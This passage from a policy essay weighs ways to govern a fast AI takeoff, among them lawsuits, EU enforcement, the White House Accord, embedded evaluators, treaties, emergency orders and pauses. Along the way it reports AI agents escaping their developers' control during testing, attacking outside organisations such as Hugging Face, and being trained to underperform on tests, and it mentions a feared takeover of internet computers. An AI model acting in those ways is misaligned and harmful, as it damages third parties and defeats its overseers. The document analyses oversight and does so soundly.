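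California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The complaint's caption cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53 (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

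Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. The state wants penalties and a court order, which could constrain OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

If a court accepts this argument, a company that breaks a published safety promise could be liable for misleading people even if no AI law covers the promise. That would make voluntary tripwires harder to ignore. But it could also lead companies to promise less, or to describe their plans so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach.

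In Europe, the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Both companies' models had attacked outside organisations during tests. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

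Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In a fast takeoff, the dangerous work would be internal research, so if the lawyers are right, a company could automate that work and stay outside the Act for as long as it released nothing. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

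Even if the Commission moves quickly, a formal investigation will open about five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, by which time a six-month takeoff would be almost over.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

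The companies will hire their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. But the deadlines are public and apply to several rivals at once, so each company can see whether the others have kept their word. That makes it easier to cooperate than if one company acted alone. The deadlines are only promises, so a company that misses one doesn't break the law, and none of the steps due by these dates specifies a capability at which a company must pause.

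### What can embedded evaluators do?

Under the plan Amodei published in September, evaluators from an organisation such as METR would work inside each leading company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods produce models with bad aims. They would have access like an employee's, so they could examine the training process as well as the finished model.

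Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He wants governments to require other leading companies to admit them too, and he reads the White House Accord as advocating similar steps across the industry.

Evaluators inside a company could confirm when a model finished training, whether staff ran the tests the framework requires, and whether public reports match internal ones. They might also notice a warning that managers missed, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

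Continuing access helps even if each check is weak. If evaluators had a 20% chance of finding a hidden research project in any given month, they would have a 74% chance of finding it within six months (1 − 0.8⁶). The real chances are unknown, and they would be much lower if the company ran the project on chips the evaluators did not know about.

If nobody has a good test for whether a model can automate AI research, giving evaluators access to a company will not provide one. Evaluators working inside the company can at least watch how much its researchers rely on the model.

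The evaluators' usefulness also depends on whom they can tell. METR's reviewers could disagree with Anthropic in public, but they could not publish the evidence the company had redacted. A duty to report to a regulator would help, because officials could see the details without publishing them.

Evaluators also have no power to make a company stop. They can warn its managers, publish what they are allowed to, or resign. A company that invited them voluntarily could send them away, though this would look bad.

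Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since officials sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful, but those officials represent an agency with legal powers, and American regulators still often delayed acting on banks they had already identified as troubled. Embedded evaluators would therefore be more useful if a law required a specific response to what they found.

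### Proposals to fix the trigger in law

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would mainly give the government information. The speed limit, Amodei's waiting period, would restrict what companies do with a new model. Pacing would tie further progress to safety.

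These principles go further than Amodei's proposal of June 2026, which he modelled on aircraft regulation. It would have required outside testing of every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. SB 53 does not name automated research as a danger. The government could have blocked the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but that power would have done little about models that companies did not release. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block internal training.

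Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks lawsuits alone do not give companies the right incentives. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for a tripwire if the harm could be irreversible.

Congress has made little progress on any of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although the White House may resist.

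Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, which argued that this would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar later called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

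A narrower ban would be hard to define. If it covered only AI that designs its successor with no human help, as in Anthropic's definition, a company could comply by having people approve each step. If it covered any use of AI in AI research, it would prohibit everyday work at the leading companies. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's code. A workable law would have to fall between these two, such as by limiting how much computing power AI systems may use for research.

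### A treaty with a trigger

A national law does not bind foreign rivals. Otto (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, therefore suggests an international if-then commitment developed at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. Each country would then have a reason to check that the others were complying.

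A reader of the proposal objected that it leaves the crucial decision to institutes that have not yet worked out how to make it. Otto accepted that others would have to fill in much of the detail, including when to pause. The proposal also doesn't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. Disagreement is likely if one country is ahead, because the leader would lose more from a halt.

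Under the treaty, companies could still develop general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (1 in 50,000), a level Otto takes from nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's example of a cap is 1% per company per month, or about 11% a year, which is more than 5,000 times as high. Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to show that it is below Otto's limit, so after the trigger the treaty would work much like a ban on more powerful general AI until the science improved.

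### Rigidity, politics and China

The usual objection to a trigger in law is that legislators will set it at the wrong point. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Governor Hochul similarly complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

A rigid rule can also become too weak. Suppose training algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient, as in Davidson's example of a fast takeoff. A company could then match a model that once needed 10²⁸ operations by using only 10²⁴, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. The leading companies would probably still use all their chips and stay above the threshold, but smaller developers could build very capable models below it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether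 to update the definition that sets this threshold, but the legislature would have to make any change.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing the required response into law and letting an agency adjust the trigger. Unlike a company amending its own framework, the agency does not profit from a looser rule. Companies or politicians may still pressure the agency, so the law could let it tighten the trigger quickly but require public notice before loosening it.

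A government that can block training could misuse that power for political ends, by punishing a company it dislikes or protecting a favoured rival. To guard against this, Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four named dangers, requiring an outside assessment first, and adding protections against favouritism. These limits would help, but how much depends on who chooses the assessors. Officials also have discretion without an AI-specific law. California's case against OpenAI relies on broad laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which leave a company less sure of what it must do than a clear trigger would.

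The third objection is that American rules would help China catch up. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as replying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security.

How convincing this reply is depends on how long the rule delays American companies. If Lifland's estimates are right, a wait of 60 to 90 days after each model could eventually use up most of the American lead over China, or all of it if the lead is only four months. But Chinese companies also copy American advances, so they would slow down too if there were fewer to copy. The reply is fairly convincing for a short waiting period, but much less convincing for a long halt without China's agreement.

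Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could alert each country to the other's accidents, but it would not require either to stop training.

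## Are rules made in advance the only governance that could act in time?

The strong thesis, that only rules made in advance can work in a fast takeoff, would be false if anyone could respond in time without them. Company leaders might choose to slow down, governments might use emergency powers, or institutions might learn to decide faster. Some people would rather stop before a takeoff can begin, and others expect no fast takeoff. Events in 2026 give some evidence about each view.

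### Leaving it to the people in charge

The case for discretion is that slowing down is more useful at some times than at others, and the people closest to the models can best tell when. In September Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that period to learn about advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, models could teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. A rule written in 2023 might have triggered a pause too early. Amodei also wants laws, not discretion alone.

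Amodei published that essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the nine hours that followed. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

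The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had cited a Bloomberg report that Altman told employees at an OpenAI staff meeting the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other companies, but that some might refuse. The companies apparently still had no such deal in early December, when Häggström complained that Amodei would not adopt the longer waiting period without guarantees from competitors.

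David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic did so to a small extent. On 30 November it revealed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

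| Case | What the company did | What it only said | What the public cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of 12 September | Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators | Leaders of four companies backed a slower pace | How much each company then slowed |
| OpenAI's talk of a joint pause | OpenAI paused some of its own training runs | It might coordinate a pause with rivals | Whether it made them a serious offer |
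| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January | It would wait longer if necessary | When the training would otherwise have begun |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic held back new advanced models from general release | Safety and security would catch up | How much its staff use those models meanwhile |

The training delay probably gained very little time. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Part of the delay may also have been a normal gap between training runs. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another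 reader replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if the company let them publish the original schedule.

The release pause does even less to address a takeoff. If Anthropic's researchers can use a model that customers cannot, the company's lead over the public grows, and the public learns less about what is coming.

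But company leaders can act fast. Anthropic's training pause in the summer of 2026 lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios reported that during the pause Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic had improvised this rule for ending the disruption within weeks.

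The best objection to relying on discretion is that AI developers may be unwilling to stop. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that leading the race to set a good example also makes others race. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), even OpenAI argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is a tripwire of sorts, but its trigger is a belief, and outsiders cannot test whether Anthropic's leaders hold it.

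To refute the strong thesis, supporters of discretion would have to show that leaders would stop even when stopping might lose them the race. A six-week delay is weak evidence that they would. Even if leaders are willing to stop, there is still some support for the weak thesis, that early rules work better than late ones, because rivals know what to expect from a published rule, which makes it safer for them to slow down too.

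### Emergency action by governments

The fastest government response of 2026 came on 12 June, before the autumn's alarm, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling them for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports Anthropic's account that officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department had no public process to follow and needed no new law.

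Speed was not enough, however, because the order controlled who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training their successors. It may have slowed research a little, since it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The government took longer in the autumn. Members of Congress urged the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. The president and the companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-October the administration also had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls a de facto licensing system for models. It had not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders could not tell which models were covered.

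At the pace of the Accord, the government would take just over nine months to respond to a takeoff, if detection took four months, as it did for Anthropic's research threshold, the agreement ten weeks, and the first steps another three months. That is too slow for a six-month takeoff, but it would use only about half of an eighteen-month one. An order like June's could be much faster if officials already knew what was happening.

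Whether they could lawfully order a halt to training is less clear. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the most promising powers as the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and consumer protection law. Each has problems:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training. But Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that Congress designed its strongest powers for steel mills and tank factories. Congress had last extended the act only through September 2026, so using it after that would depend on another extension.
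- Export controls cover sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself, so calling that a release is a stretch. It describes the legal basis of the June order as "novel and uncertain". A halt to training inside one American company would involve even less that looks like an export.
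- Emergency economic powers reach foreign transactions, but Congress has barred the president from using them to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Another Lawfare article dismisses them fairly quickly as a basis for making companies submit models for vetting.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about existing powers, but concedes that some of its proposals, including an agency that could compel audits, may need Congress to act. A company might also obey an order first and sue later, because a halt of a few weeks could end before a court ruled on it. At least one company sued over the June order 11 days after the department issued it, and the order was no longer in effect a week after the suit.

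Officials also have to see an emergency before they can act on it. In June they had reports of ways around a model's safeguards. In July, Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack on its systems (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, a researcher's public resignation added to the alarm, less than two months before an election. A takeoff inside one company might come with no such warning.

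Critics also object that a government improvising in secret can act arbitrarily. Commerce did not publicly explain why it had singled out Anthropic, which another department had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, officials may be left with only private orders to individual companies.

Supporters of emergency action could refute the strong thesis by showing that the government would notice a takeoff without an accident and could stop research as well as sales. Even then, the June order would still be a good argument for the weak thesis. With a law already in place, the department could have acted just as quickly, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

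### Making institutions faster

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If institutions were faster, they might not need to settle every response in advance.

AI could make inspection and detection much faster. The AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors could review all of a company's research for signs that staff had trained a model to do badly on tests. An AI auditor could also look at trade secrets that a company would hide from a human rival or official, because its memory can be wiped afterwards.

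AI would speed up decisions less than it would speed up drafting and analysis. California took about nine months to pass SB 53. If a third of that time went to drafting and analysis, and AI made this work ten times as fast, the law would still take 6.3 months, because hearings, negotiation and votes would take the other six. AI might help with negotiation too, but legislators would still have to agree.

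The people relying on AI auditors would also have to trust them. Companies often understand their models weeks or months before the government does, so officials might be checking a company's best model with a weaker one. If they borrowed the company's model, it might share the flaws they were looking for.

Lawmakers can avoid most of the delay by giving an agency authority in advance without fixing exactly when it must act. The AI Futures Project's adjustable limits on computing and Amodei's extendable waiting period would both work this way.

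*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes combining a fixed rule with some discretion. A company would file a short fingerprint of a new model's exact weights with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, starting at perhaps 10 days and rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. A standards body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

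The slowness of American bank regulators is a warning about this approach. Officials who are allowed to act can also choose to wait, especially if a company insists that its research is safe and that China is catching up. A default rule helps because the restriction stays in place if officials do nothing.

An agency given authority in advance could respond to dangers nobody had listed, so if "rules" means fixed thresholds, rules are not the only governance that could act in time. But somebody would have to create the agency, hire its staff and give it access before the takeoff, so this example doesn't refute the broader claim that only preparations made in advance can work. Refuting that claim would require showing that existing institutions could become fast enough once the takeoff had started.

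### Stopping before a takeoff starts

Others accept that a late response would fail and conclude that waiting for a threshold is also too dangerous. The best-known group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 its researchers proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They want the ban to last until people can develop such systems safely.

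Some worry that AI may pass a tripwire without anyone noticing. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 km/h does little to help if the driver does not know where the edge is.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

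The main objection is that a stop might not hold. Amodei thinks stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and Leicht calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. Anthropic acknowledged in June that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Giansiracusa put the chance of any slowdown at zero, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Musk endorsed the idea three months later, though that is much easier than actually slowing down.

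A related dispute is whether one company should stop alone and use the publicity to persuade others, a strategy its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström, Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin are in favour, and the writer Scott Alexander is against. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example of the case against. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets there first, and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

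(0.4 × 80%) + (0.6 × 60%) = 68%

If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, this falls to 60%. But suppose stopping has some chance, *p*, of bringing about an international halt, which raises the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then better if:

95*p* + 60(1 − *p*) > 68, so *p* must be above about 23%

If Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, any chance of causing a halt makes stopping worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much safer Anthropic is and how persuasive its example would be, and nobody has good evidence on either.

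Stopping first is itself a rule made before the takeoff, so it does not refute the strong thesis, but it does challenge tripwires that wait for a future test result. Its supporters would have to show that countries could agree on a stop and verify it before anything terrible had happened, and that a tripwire with a very wide safety margin would not do nearly as well. They would also need a rule for when to restart. Halting "until we know how to do it safely" requires a test and someone to judge it, so the weak thesis applies to the end of the halt even if the halt begins at once.

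### Building the brakes without using them yet

Staff at the leading companies took a position between stopping immediately and trusting discretion. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

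The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, strongly endorses the request and reads it as a sign that many staff are frightened by how fast automated research could go.

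This position is easy to agree with because it postpones the hardest question. People who expect a takeoff next year and people who doubt there will be one can both support better ways of verifying how companies use their chips. These tools would also speed up the response, whoever decided to use them. But without a trigger set in advance, the decision would come when AI was most valuable and the leaders had the most to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as sharing the view that none could risk slowing down alone.

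In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework and set it up immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That is close to the strong thesis, except that the legislators asked the companies to write the rules.

### If AI is a normal technology

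The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a fast takeoff. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. A new method has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. In risky areas such as medicine, safety requirements slow this down further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt. They also do not think that greater intelligence automatically gives a machine power over the world.

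They recommend resilience, which means making society better at limiting and recovering from damage of any kind. They are wary of policies built around superintelligence, such as restricting advanced AI to a few controlled developers, because these policies concentrate power and could leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed.

The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this view, because the company noticed and contained the intruders even though it had no warning and no special rule to rely on. Amodei draws the opposite lesson, fearing that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Resilience works if each failure is small enough to learn from, so the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly the failures will grow.

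The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an AI company can adopt its own product without waiting for the rest of the economy. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not prevent a software-only takeoff inside a company that adopts AI this quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that writing code is only part of research, and a model still has to act in the world before it can do much harm.

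To refute the strong thesis, its critics would have to show that bottlenecks will keep AI research from accelerating for long, or that even a very capable model could not do irreversible damage before people responded. The measurements from 2026 leave both questions open. If the critics are right, lawmakers have years to act through the ordinary process, and a threshold written today would probably target the wrong danger. The weak thesis would still hold for some of the measures they favour, such as monitoring AI failures, because incident records are much more useful if collection starts before a serious incident.
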